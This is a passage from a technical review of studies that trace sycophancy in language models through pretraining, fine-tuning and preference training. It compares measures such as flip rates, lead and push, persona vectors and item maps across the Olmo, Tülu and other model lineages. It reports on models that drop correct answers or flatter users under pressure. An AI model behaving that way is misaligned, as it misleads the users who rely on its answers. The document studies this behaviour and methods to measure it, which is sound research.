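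For the advice test, the published average uses four of the seven available measures. It omits, for example, how often the model avoids giving direct guidance to posters in the wrong, which rose at the DPO stage from 65.8% to 83.9% for Olmo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% for Tülu 3. Averaging all seven measures would turn Tülu 3's fall of 0.8 points into a rise of 1.5, increasing the number of rises from four to five out of nine. It would also shrink Olmo 3's rise from 4.0 points to 1.2, because the DPO model, though more soothing, accepted the framing of posters in the wrong much less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%).

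### The rise after RLVR

The largest late increase came after the preference stage, when Olmo 3's opinion score rose from 81.8 to 93.5 during RLVR. That is more than half of its total rise since the base model. Agreement on political questions rose most, from 75.2% to 93.0%. Agreement on questions about language research, which had not changed during DPO, rose from 79.8% to 92.5%. The rebuttal score rose by 4.1 points, slightly more than during DPO.

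Measured from SFT to the final checkpoint, sycophancy still rose in four of nine comparisons, but the average rise was 8.2 points instead of 4.2. The lowest ratio of the SFT score to the later score was 85% instead of 92%.

Although this stage is named for verifiable rewards, Qwen3 32B scores its general-chat responses. If it gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user, training would reinforce them. Some of the rise in agreement with political opinions would then come from a judge's scores, even though the rise occurs outside the preference stage. The rise could also be chance drift in a habit that the reward doesn't control, which Feng and colleagues saw in other models. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation. Ai2 publishes numbered steps from within post-training, so a researcher could check when the rise began. Rerunning the stage without the chat prompts would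 test the first explanation directly.

### Base models that do not converse

Base checkpoints have no chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave them plain text transcripts. In the rebuttal test, the transcript ended with the label "Revised Answer:", which implies the answer should change. The prompts for later checkpoints had no such label. This difference may partly explain why all three base models gave up correct answers more often than their SFT versions did.

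In the advice test, many base model responses were repetitive or invented further questions. GPT-4o mini judged only 15–48% of them coherent and responsive, and the table above includes only those for the base models. For Olmo 3, this filter raises the base average from 36.9 to 52.9, which reduces the measured increase at SFT from 47 points to 31. That 16-point difference is more than twice the largest change at a preference stage in the table.

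In a related test, models gave a one-word verdict on whether a Reddit poster was at fault. When the poster was in the wrong, the Olmo 3 base model sided with them 99.7% of the time and the SmolLM3 base model 0.2% of the time. Each model gave the same verdict almost every time, whatever the post described, so neither figure reflects a moral judgment.

SmolLM3's rebuttal score was 65.9 for the base model, 24.5 at the later mid-training checkpoint, and 53.4 after SFT. SFT therefore lowered sycophancy compared with the base model but more than doubled it compared with the mid-training checkpoint. The mid-training checkpoint writes out its reasoning as ordinary text, which makes its scores hard to compare with the others.

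Comparing SFT with the preference stage avoids most of these problems because both checkpoints use the same chat format and nearly all their responses are coherent. The tests therefore give better evidence about what preference training added than about how much sycophancy came from pretraining versus SFT.

### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data that might be responsible. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. The researchers took 450 items from the opinion test and ran each through the model twice, once followed by the letter of the option that agrees with the user and once by the other letter. If a₊ and a₋ are the activations at those two letters, the *sycophancy direction* is

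v = average of (a₊ − a₋).

The agreeing option was A in half the items and B in the other half, so that the direction would not simply encode a preference for one letter. The researchers then scored each training example x by how far it lies along this direction:

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v/‖v‖.

Here ā(x) is the average activation over the tokens of the response, and μ is the same average over all the scored training data. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than average training data does.

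To check that the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations while the model responded to 20 prompts that sought approval for dubious claims, plans or work. An LLM judge rated the sycophancy of the responses from 0 to 100. At the strongest setting, the rating rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for Olmo 3. Subtracting the direction lowered Olmo 3's rating by 11 points. Adding it at a different layer raised the rating by 7.2 points, still far less than for the other two models. The evidence for the direction is therefore weakest in Olmo 3, the family in which preference training raised every score.

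SFT and preference data had similar average scores. For Olmo 3 they were +0.052 and +0.066, for SmolLM3 both were +0.025, and for Tülu 3 they were +0.014 and +0.001. But the models trained on far more SFT data. Olmo 3 trained on 2.15 million SFT examples twice and 260,000 preference pairs once, a ratio of about 17 to 1. The ratio was 43 to 1 for SmolLM3 and 7 to 1 for Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

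Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour. For Olmo 3, for instance, the three highest-scoring datasets contain mathematics problems and Python exercises. In one typical example, a farmer weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the response explains how to calculate a percentage change without flattering or agreeing with anyone. They observe that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the score may be measuring that style. Very short answers also receive extreme scores, which inflates the results for some datasets.

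Blank and colleagues' retraining experiments offer a stricter test of the score. The delta-learning pairs raised Olmo 3's capitulation rate about three times as much as the judged pairs did, but the score did not reflect this difference. The chosen responses in the two sets score almost the same on the sycophancy direction, +0.069 and +0.061, with overlapping margins of error.

Preference training learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, so the difference in their scores should be more informative than the average. The chosen responses scored higher in all three families, by 0.025 for SmolLM3, 0.020 for Olmo 3 and 0.021 for Tülu 3. Although these differences are nearly equal, the families changed in opposite ways on the rebuttal test. One reason may be that the direction comes from opinion questions and doesn't capture capitulation. Fel and colleagues, who built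 a direction specifically for capitulation, still couldn't use it to find a clear source in the data.

Multiplying average scores by the number of examples also assumes that imitating one response has the same effect as learning from one pair, although the two stages use different objectives and learning rates. The method can't score the RLVR data, because those datasets contain prompts and rewards but no responses. The analysis therefore omits the stage where Olmo 3's opinion score rose most.

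Preferences could also have entered through SFT, because frontier models already trained on preferences wrote many of the SFT responses. A student could pick up their habits by imitation before its own preference stage. Yang and colleagues say they can't measure this influence without the frontier models' training recipes. As a preliminary check, they scored pairs of human-written Reddit replies along the sycophancy direction, and the reply that readers preferred scored higher in about 52% of pairs. This is only weak evidence against a human preference for sycophancy, because the direction may not measure sycophancy well in human writing.

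### Why the two studies differ on Olmo 3

Blank and colleagues tested the same Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints. Both studies found a rise for Olmo 3 at the DPO stage and a small fall for Tülu 3. The table compares the rates at which the models gave up correct answers. SycEval is Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, and the MMLU rows come from Blank and colleagues.

| Measurement | Olmo 3, SFT to DPO | Change | Tülu 3, SFT to DPO | Change |
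|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, all questions | 60.5 to 63.8 | +3.3 | 50.9 to 45.1 | −5.8 |
| SycEval, mathematics | 46.9 to 53.5 | +6.6 | 27.6 to 23.0 | −4.6 |
| SycEval, medicine | 86.7 to 82.2 | −4.5 | 79.6 to 69.9 | −9.7 |
| MMLU, user names no option | 12.5 to 31.6 | +19.1 | 11.4 to 7.0 | −4.4 |
| MMLU, user names a wrong option | 97.5 to 96.7 | −0.8 | 71.4 to 61.2 | −10.2 |

For Tülu 3, the main results are close, at −5.8 and −4.4 points. For Olmo 3, Blank and colleagues found a rise of 19.1 points, almost six times the 3.3 points that Yang and colleagues found.

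The most likely reason is the difference in what the user says. Every SycEval rebuttal proposes a specific wrong answer, while the 11 objections in Blank and colleagues' main test only claim or hint that the model is wrong. In their additional test, where the user named a wrong option, the rise at DPO disappeared. The effect also varied widely with wording among the 11 objections. DPO raised the rate from 10.3% to 59.5% for one and from 0.1% to 3.3% for another, so a different selection could have produced a much smaller or larger average.

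The tests also differ in how the model replies. Blank and colleagues required a single letter, which left the model no room to recheck its answer. SycEval allows up to 756 tokens, so the model can work through the problem before responding to the rebuttal. This may explain why the Olmo 3 SFT model adopted the user's wrong answer 97.5% of the time on MMLU but gave up 46.9% of its correct answers in SycEval mathematics. Half of SycEval's rebuttals also come before the model has answered, a condition Blank and colleagues did not test.

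Blank and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions at every stage, all easy enough for every model to answer. SycEval scores each checkpoint only on the questions it answered correctly, so the set of questions changes during training. For example, an SFT model might answer 300 questions correctly and give in on 60% of attempts. After DPO, it might behave the same on those questions but also answer 20 new ones correctly, giving in on 90% of attempts on the new ones because it is less confident about them. Its score would then rise to about 62%. Learning to answer more questions can therefore raise a model's sycophancy score in SycEval, and this effect could account for part of a change as small as 3.3 points.

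The studies also graded replies differently. Blank and colleagues used a program to read the letter in each reply, while Yang and colleagues used an LLM judge. The judge's task was hardest on the medical questions, where Olmo 3's score fell after DPO. On these questions, the model also accepted fewer valid corrections, 77.0% instead of 85.3%. It may just have become firmer in medicine, so a test needs to separate the user's influence from the model's firmness.

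The studies' conclusions are compatible, because the large rise at DPO occurs when users object without proposing an answer. To measure how much each difference in method contributes, researchers could use Blank and colleagues' 11 objections on the SycEval mathematics problems, let the models show their working, and score only the problems that both checkpoints first answered correctly.

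## Separating the user's influence from the model's firmness

A sycophancy score usually counts how often a user's remark changes a correct answer. That count depends both on how strongly the remark influences the model and on how strongly the model already preferred its answer. If training makes a model more confident in all its answers, the score falls even though users influence it as much as before. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues published a method that measures the two separately and applied it to 13 checkpoints from five lineages.

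### Lead, push and flip

Yao and colleagues present each multiple-choice question twice, first alone and then preceded by a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." Both times, they measure the probability the model gives each option.

Let a be the model's answer to the question alone and x the option that the sentence names. Write p₀ for the probabilities without the sentence and pₛ for those with it. The *lead* is

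lead = ln p₀(a) − ln p₀(x),

which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a over x. Its unit is the logit. At a lead of 0 the two options are equally likely, and at a lead of 1 the model's own answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The *push* is the part of the lead that the sentence takes away:

push = lead − [ln pₛ(a) − ln pₛ(x)].

A *flip* occurs when x becomes the most probable option, which requires a push at least as large as the lead. With more than two options, even a large push may not produce a flip, because a third option can become the most probable.

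Suppose a user's sentence exerts a push of 1.14 on two questions with two options each. On the first question, the model's own answer has a lead of 0.51, which gives it a probability of 62%. The sentence lowers this to 35%, and the answer flips. On the second, the lead is 1.25 and the probability falls from 78% to 53%, so the answer stays the same. The user had the same influence on both questions, but a flip rate counts only the first.

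Suppose a model has a lead of 0.51 on 40 of its 100 correct answers and 1.25 on the other 60. The sentence flips the 40 weaker answers. If training raises the lead to 1.25 on 20 of them, the flip rate falls from 40% to 20% even though the push hasn't changed. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct. A model with a lead of 1.25 for a wrong answer would keep it after a correction that pushes by 1.14.

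### The checkpoints and the suggestions

Yao and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2, and the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3. They also used the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

The questions came from MMLU and three other sets: one of school science questions, one built around common misconceptions, and one from earlier sycophancy research. For each question, the team picked one wrong option at random and used it for every checkpoint. They wrote 40 sentences that name an option, varying who makes the claim, how reliable that person is and how forcefully they put it. One sentence mentions an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B"), to measure how much naming a letter raises that letter's probability.

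To compare sentences fairly, the team sorted the questions that a checkpoint answered correctly into five equal groups by lead and reported the push and the flip rate for each group.

### Post-training makes answers firmer

Post-training increased the median lead of the model's first choice over its second by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the lineage and the dataset. Accuracy barely rose. On MMLU, OLMo 2 answered 56% of questions correctly as a base model and 57% after post-training. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 0.89 or more, far above their accuracy.

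Within a checkpoint, the push from "I think the answer is B" differed by at most a factor of two or three between the least firm and firmest answers, while the lead grew several-fold. Most of the variation in flip rates therefore came from differences in the lead. When the claim came before the question, the post-trained checkpoints flipped less often than their base models, even though the claim pushed them at least as strongly.

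*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found much the same with 56 open-weight models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the true answer and one plausible wrong answer, which an added sentence endorsed. The true answer's median lead was 10.75 logits larger in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, and the tuned models flipped on 16.3% of the items, compared with 23.3% for the base models. The added sentence's push was also larger in the tuned models, by a median of 2.67 logits.

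A bigger push in logits need not mean that the user has more influence. Suppose training multiplied all of a model's log-odds by four. The leads in the earlier example would become 2.04 and 5.00 and the push 4.56, but the same answers would flip. De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each push by the spread of that model's leads. On this scale, they could not distinguish the change in push from zero, while the gain in lead remained clear.

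The same arithmetic is a problem for Yao and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints at equal leads. The stretched model in the example would choose the same option as the original on every prompt, but at a lead of 2.04 it flips and the original does not, so it seems easier to sway.

In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the instruction-tuned model was more robust than its base under the most damaging kind of pressure, but five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning cut flips by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief, by 6.3 when the sentence cited other people or an expert, and by only 0.7 when the user offered a bribe. Under bribery, tuning made the median answer much safer, but it prevented 327 flips among answers near the tipping point and caused 301 others, so the median overstates the benefit. All these paired comparisons rest on 87 distinct questions, so the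 averages are less precise than the 28,704 observations suggest.

### Deference is already in the base models

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested shifted toward the option in the added sentence, and the size of the shift depended on the sentence. A professor's statement, for example, caused a larger shift than that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Using ten pairs of sentences, the team checked whether the sentence that caused the larger shift in each base model also did so in its released descendants. It did in 196 of 200 comparisons across lineages and datasets.

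This agreement is impressive, but it covers ten pairs that the team selected, and post-training reordered sentences in the middle of the ranking. Only one of the ten pairs compares a credible source with a discredited one. The others mostly compare forceful with mild wording, the user with a professor, or an endorsement with a bare mention.

Base models also distinguish only slightly between sources. Merely mentioning an option had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. The unreliable stranger's endorsement had about the same effect as a mention, and the professor's or the user's had about one logit more. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, that one-logit difference grew to between two and four logits, while the Llama lineages stayed close to their base. After post-training, the unreliable stranger's endorsement also had slightly less effect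 than a mention. Base models therefore give some weight to who is speaking, but much of what looks like deference in them is a response to seeing the option's letter.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in Llama 3.1 8B. Its results support the view that the user's influence on the answer originates in pretraining. Of the ten early heads with the largest effect on whether the user's opinion reaches the answer, seven were the same in the base and Instruct versions, as were nine of the ten late ones. The effect of the early heads more than doubled after tuning.

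*When Truth Is Overridden* reports that a plain statement of opinion reliably makes models agree, but that users' claims about their own expertise have a negligible effect. This result and Yao and colleagues' can both be true, because the professor in Yao and colleagues' sentences is a third party, not the user. De Marez and colleagues also found that models flipped less than 1% of the time when the user claimed to be a professor or a child but endorsed no answer, compared with 55% when an expert endorsed the wrong answer.

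### Capitulation appears after post-training

To test capitulation, Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then sent a reply from the user. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter after that reply, so the comparison uses only the base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models dropped at most 20% of their correct MMLU answers in each fifth ranked by firmness, except in the two loosest fifths for Qwen2.5. They dropped almost none of their firmest answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness. The released models dropped more than half of their answers in the loosest fifth, where Llama 3.1 Instruct dropped nearly all, and between 6% and 52% in the firmest fifth. The base models dropped a larger share of their correct answers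 on the dataset from earlier sycophancy research, whose questions have only two options.

Stretching the log-odds never changes which option ranks first, so it can't explain this difference. Post-training must have changed how the models respond to an objection. The effect of each stage varies with the recipe. Tülu 3 gave in most after SFT and less after DPO, in line with what Blank and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found, whereas OLMo 2 gave in more after each successive stage.

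Naming an alternative answer had a much larger effect. Putting "I think the answer is B" before the question flipped 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers. Sending the same sentence as a reply after the model had answered flipped 61–100%. The next table gives the results for each model's firmest fifth of answers, where a user's unsupported opinion should matter least.

| Model | Firmest answers that flip to the option the user names |
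|---|---|
| Mistral base | None |
| Llama 3.1 base | About half |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | About a quarter |
| Tülu 3, SFT to final | Between a third and three quarters, depending on the stage |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct | Nearly all |
| OLMo 2, SFT to final | All |

Yao and colleagues call this compliance because a model weighing evidence would give up loose answers more readily than firm ones. The label fits OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct, but not Qwen2.5 Instruct, which gave up nearly all of its loosest answers and only about a quarter of its firmest. Llama 3.1's base model, which has had no post-training, also flipped about half of its answers at every lead, and this complicates the claim that post-training creates the behaviour. The paper's concluding statement that post-trained models give up answers "at a rate unrelated to how firmly they hold it" is too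 broad, because firmness still gave an answer some protection after a bare objection.

### A conflicting result for base models

The distinction between the two behaviours explains part of a long disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. Studies that found it in pretrained models had mostly put the user's view in the prompt, while several that attributed it to post-training had challenged finished assistants in conversation. The distinction doesn't fully account for the results of *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put cues in the prompt and found that most base models hardly yielded to them.

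They tested the base and Instruct versions of five models with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, a distracting fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and an invented earlier reply in which the model had already chosen the wrong option. They counted flips, the cases in which a model switched from its correct answer to the cued one, and four of the five base models had 0.2–3.9% as many as their Instruct versions. But the base models answered far fewer questions correctly to begin with, so they had fewer chances to flip. The table instead gives flips as a share of all cases in which the model either kept its correct answer or flipped.

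| Model | Base, flips / cases | Base rate | Instruct, flips / cases | Instruct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 3,173 | 0.3% | 5,953 / 12,686 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 / 3,987 | 1.6% | 5,222 / 16,458 | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 / 1,437 | 6.6% | 5,626 / 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 / 3,707 | 7.6% | 7,146 / 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 / 10,248 | 54% | 3,677 / 15,583 | 24% |

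The contrast shrinks but remains large for every model except Qwen2.5. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base model may behave differently because its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to write and filter some of its pretraining text, though they could not test this.

When the prompt suggests an answer, Yao and colleagues found that base models flip more than their descendants, while Gupta and colleagues found that they flip far less. The studies' formats may explain some of this difference. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the chat format of the finished assistants and took the most probable of 16 letters as the answer. Yao and colleagues considered only the letters offered as options, immediately after the word "Answer:". A base model that chose nearly the same letter for every question would sometimes be right by luck and would rarely appear to yield, much as the Olmo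 3 base model gave almost every Reddit poster the same verdict. Checking how often each base model chose each letter would show whether this happened here.

The evidence Gupta and colleagues found inside the models fits better with pretraining as the source of deference. They trained simple classifiers on the base models' activations to identify the prompts on which the Instruct version had yielded. The signal was clear when the cue was a suggested answer and almost absent for the other cues. This suggests that the base models represented the user's suggestion internally even when it didn't change their answer.

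Gupta and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 stage by stage. Among questions that the model first answered correctly, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, the largest change between any two released stages. They left out the "Are you sure?" test, so their results are little evidence of whether a model drops an answer when the user objects.

### What a single letter leaves out

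All three groups asked for an immediate choice among fixed options. Yao and colleagues confirmed that the letter a model wrote matched the one they read from its probabilities at least 98.5% of the time, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. A longer reply could still reach a different answer. Gupta and colleagues ran a pilot in which models reasoned before answering, and the internal direction they found was largely unrelated to the one for immediate answers, so models may respond to pressure differently when they reason first. Yao and colleagues' main tests stop after a single reply from the user, so they don't cover repeated pressure.

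None of the three studies asked people to judge the answers. The lead is based on the model's probabilities, but a reader sees only the wording. A model can be almost certain of a wrong answer and phrase it tentatively, or barely prefer it and state it flatly. Two checkpoints with identical leads and pushes could therefore have quite different false positive rates.

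## Following the behaviour from early pretraining to release

*Are You Sure?* (2023), an early study of models that drop their answers when challenged, left open whether the habit comes only from fine-tuning data or also from pretraining. Testing a finished base model can't show when the habit appeared, because it covers only the end of pretraining. Huang and Cai therefore tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. They asked when models begin to yield to users, and whether a released model yields on the same questions as its earlier checkpoints did.

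### A verdict the model did not choose

Each trial starts with a short first-person account of something the narrator did. In one, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user asks whether this was morally wrong or acceptable, and the researchers write the assistant's verdict instead of letting the model answer. They run every account twice, once with each verdict. This *planted verdict* gives every checkpoint the same first answer, so, unlike in SycEval, the set of questions stays the same as a model learns.

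The user then sends one more message. It may state an opinion (for example, that the user is fairly confident the action was acceptable), ask a question that names no verdict, such as "Are you sure?", or neutrally remark that the user has been looking at the question again this evening. The model then gives a final verdict, and the researchers read the probabilities it assigns to the two verdict words. They used 240 accounts from ETHICS, a public collection of moral judgments.

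Models drop planted verdicts even when nobody objects, so without the neutral remark for comparison, a researcher would attribute changes to the user's objection that would have happened anyway. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time without an objection. A model that ignored the planted verdict completely would average 50%, because it would give the same answer whichever of the two verdicts was planted and so contradict one of them.

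Let N, O and S be the rates at which a model drops the planted verdict after a neutral remark, an opposing opinion and a supporting opinion. Huang and Cai's two main measures then reduce to

capitulation = O − N

deference = (O − S) / 2.

Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons a verdict because of an opposing opinion. Deference is how far the model follows the user's stated view regardless of the planted verdict, with a maximum of 0.5 when it always does. The finished Olmo 3 7B base model scored 0.54 on capitulation and 0.42 on deference, so it already followed the user most of the time before any post-training.

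### When models begin to yield

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, the stage at which Ai2 added instructions to the data. The next table breaks this down. Some of its rates are calculated from the published scores using the formulas above.

| Measure | End of first pretraining stage | 2,000 steps into mid-training |
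|---|---|---|
| Drops the verdict after a neutral remark (N) | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Drops it after an opposing opinion (O) | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Drops it after a supporting opinion (S) | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Capitulation | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.21 | 0.43 |

About two fifths of the rise in capitulation came from the neutral rate, which fell by 0.14 as the model began to keep its planted verdict when the user applied no pressure. Before mid-training, the model dropped the verdict so often without pressure that there was little for a user to overturn.

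Huang and Cai also tested putting the user's opinion in the first message, with no planted verdict. Deference in that condition stayed at 0.33–0.34 while the other measures rose sharply. The model could already pick up an opinion from a prompt, and mid-training mainly changed how it handled an opinion that arrived later in a conversation. Bare challenges took longer to have an effect. Capitulation to them was 0.03 below the neutral rate at step 2,000 and 0.17 above it at step 4,000.

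The timing depends on the conversation format. The mid-training rise appears with plain User and Assistant lines. In the finished model's chat format, the early checkpoints failed a basic test of distinguishing clearly wrong acts from acceptable ones, so it is unknown whether the same rise would appear there.

Other families started yielding at different points in training. K2 Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first available checkpoint, and its scores showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training. For Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT and 0.30 in the released model. Huang and Cai link each starting point to the lineage's training data. But Apertus's scores stayed low until SFT even though its pretraining mix also included instruction-style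 text, so the presence of such text is not enough to predict when yielding begins.

Across 29 lineages, post-training then changed capitulation by a median of 0.11 between the base and released models, raising it in some and lowering it in others. For Olmo 3 7B, the Instruct route lowered it and the Think route raised it, each by about 0.15 or less. The Think figure is less certain because the researchers had these models answer without their usual reasoning.

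### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can give in to pressure equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai call the record of how much a model shifts under pressure on each question its *item map*. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint's item map predicts the released model's.

Two maps could look alike simply because both models waver on the same questions without any pressure. To rule this out, the researchers first predicted the released model's map from how the earlier checkpoint answered after a neutral remark or no remark. They then added the earlier checkpoint's own map to the prediction and measured how much the error fell on questions they had kept out of the fitting:

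share of error removed = 1 − (error with the map) / (error without it).

The share is 100% for the released model itself, 0% for a checkpoint whose map does not improve the prediction, and negative if the map makes the prediction worse. In the table, a *sibling* is a finished model trained differently from the same base.

| Released model | Base | Own SFT | Own DPO | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
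| Tülu 3 8B | 3% | 44% | 85% | 19% (Llama 3.1 Instruct) |
| Tülu 3 70B | −1% | 69% | 98% | 44% (Hermes 3) |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 15% | 46% | 92% | 11% (Olmo 3 Think) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 9% | 92% | 93% | 14% (Olmo 3 Instruct) |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 4% | 41% | 93% | 17% (Olmo 3 Think) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 14% | 90% | 94% | 21% (Olmo 3 Instruct) |

The base model's map poorly predicts the released model's, even where the base model already yields a great deal. Across 29 lineages, the median base model's map removed only 3% of the prediction error. SFT sets part of the final map and DPO sets most of it, while RLVR usually changes little afterwards. However, the 32B version of OLMo 2 acquired most of its map during RLVR.

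For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error in predicting the release, compared with 19% for a sibling. This comparison favours the checkpoint, because only one short stage separates it from the release, whereas a sibling differs by the whole of post-training. The SFT checkpoint offers a fairer comparison, since the model still had to go through DPO and RLVR, and it removed 44%. The Olmo 3 Instruct and Think models share an SFT checkpoint, yet at 7B neither removes more than 14% of the error in predicting the other.

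Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the account of the peanut cookies, an opposing opinion raised the probability of dropping the planted verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. Someone who tested only Meta's model on this account would have badly underestimated the effect on Hermes 3.

The map hardly settles during pretraining. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 lineages, one checkpoint's map typically removed between 1% and 13% of the error in predicting the next one's. K2 Horizon's map was much steadier between successive mid-training checkpoints, removing 60% of the error for the 3.7B model and 43% for the 7B, but it still predicted little about the released model.

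RL-Zero, the Olmo 3 route that skips SFT and DPO, serves as a control. Using a map that pools all the kinds of pressure, the base model removed 94% of the error for the version trained on mathematics, 91% for code and 33% for instruction following. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers in mathematics and code left the base model's weak points almost unchanged, so producing a finished model doesn't by itself change them. The much lower figure for instruction following suggests that the content of the training matters too.

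Huang and Cai used the maps to identify the 48 questions, a fifth of the total, on which Tülu 3 70B yields most under pressure. The map from the model's own DPO checkpoint identified 90% of them and a sibling model's map identified 50%, compared with 20% for random selection. Choosing the questions on which the model changed its answer most often without pressure found none of them, partly because answers that already change often have less room to change more. Researchers who can't obtain a model's earlier checkpoints have to rely on predictions like those from the sibling.

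An auditor could also use a model's internal activations. Adding a simple readout of them improved predictions from base and sibling models, by as much as 26 points for a 32B sibling, but the ranking of sources stayed the same for four of the five models tested.

These results do not show how much of a final map the recipe determines. Feng and colleagues found variation between reruns, so a second run of Tülu 3's DPO stage from the same SFT checkpoint might produce a different map. The 85% would then describe only the original run.

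In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained different base models on each other's instruction data to see whether cognitive biases, meaning choices that depart from logical decision-making, followed the pretraining or the fine-tuning. They traced the biases mainly to pretraining, which seems to conflict with Huang and Cai's result, but the two studies measure different things. Huang and Cai subtract whatever a model's answers without pressure can explain, and for a typical released model those answers explained 71% of the pressure effects on moral accounts. The 19% figure leaves out that part, where models from the same base may well share tendencies.

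### A direction that exists before the behaviour

A model can have an internal representation of flattery long before it starts giving in to users. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for one at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. Early checkpoints can't follow instructions, so the team gave them a text to continue about a character called Alex, who either couldn't bear to displease anyone or prided himself on honesty. The text ended with a situation such as a friend asking for praise of a business idea. An LLM judge scored the continuations, and the team kept the coherent ones that showed the intended trait. The *persona vector* v is the average activation over the flattering continuations minus the average over the honest ones.

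To test the vector, the team added it to the model's activations while the model wrote new text:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here h is the activation at one layer, μ is the typical length of an activation there, and c sets the strength of the intervention. For sycophancy in Olmo 3, c was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. This is a strong intervention, and it shows what the model can be made to do rather than what it does without steering.

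The method first worked after 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens out of 6 trillion. Vectors from that period also made the finished Instruct model more sycophantic, although vectors from later checkpoints worked better. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, nor did vectors built after shuffling the labels on the flattering and honest texts. The real vectors had three to ten times as much effect as these controls. Before 0.22%, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work, so the representation may have formed earlier.

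The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vector at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the later one. The component they share is enough to steer the finished model, but most of the direction changed during pretraining. This supports a weaker claim than those of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who conclude that the same direction persists through post-training, and Yao and colleagues, who describe it as inherited unchanged.

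The early appearance makes sense because web text contains flatterers, salespeople and nervous employees, and a model can predict what they write next more easily if it represents flattery. A base model has no fixed role in a conversation, so this representation does not make flattery its own habit. The representation affects the model's output only when something in the text, or a researcher, activates it. Training as an assistant can later make a user's objection one of the things that activate it.

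Apertus 8B shows the delay within one model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a working sycophancy vector from its first public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but Huang and Cai found that capitulation didn't rise until SFT.

The vector is also only one of several that researchers call a sycophancy direction. Gupta and colleagues compared the direction for following misleading cues in base and finished models. In four of their five families, the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.04–0.10, and the signal was three to five times stronger after post-training. A model may therefore learn what flattery sounds like long before it learns to give up its answer when a user disagrees.

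This difference may also explain why two findings about DPO in Olmo 3 seem to conflict. Adding the sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO than after SFT, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret as DPO suppressing the trait. But Blank and colleagues found that the same stage made the model much quicker to drop correct answers. DPO could have made the model harder to push into flattery in general but more responsive to objections.

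### What moral questions and planted verdicts change

Huang and Cai's result for Olmo 3 Instruct also seems to contradict the rise in capitulation at DPO. Some of the conflict comes from different starting points. Blank and colleagues compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints, whereas the fall of up to 0.15 is measured from the base model to the release. Capitulation could therefore drop at SFT and rise again at DPO.

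The type of question matters more. Huang and Cai repeated the trials at some checkpoints with 240 factual claims, half true and half false, and asked whether each was true or false. On these claims, Olmo 3 7B Instruct yielded more than its base model.

| Model | Capitulation on factual claims, plain labels, base to release | With the chat format, base to release |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
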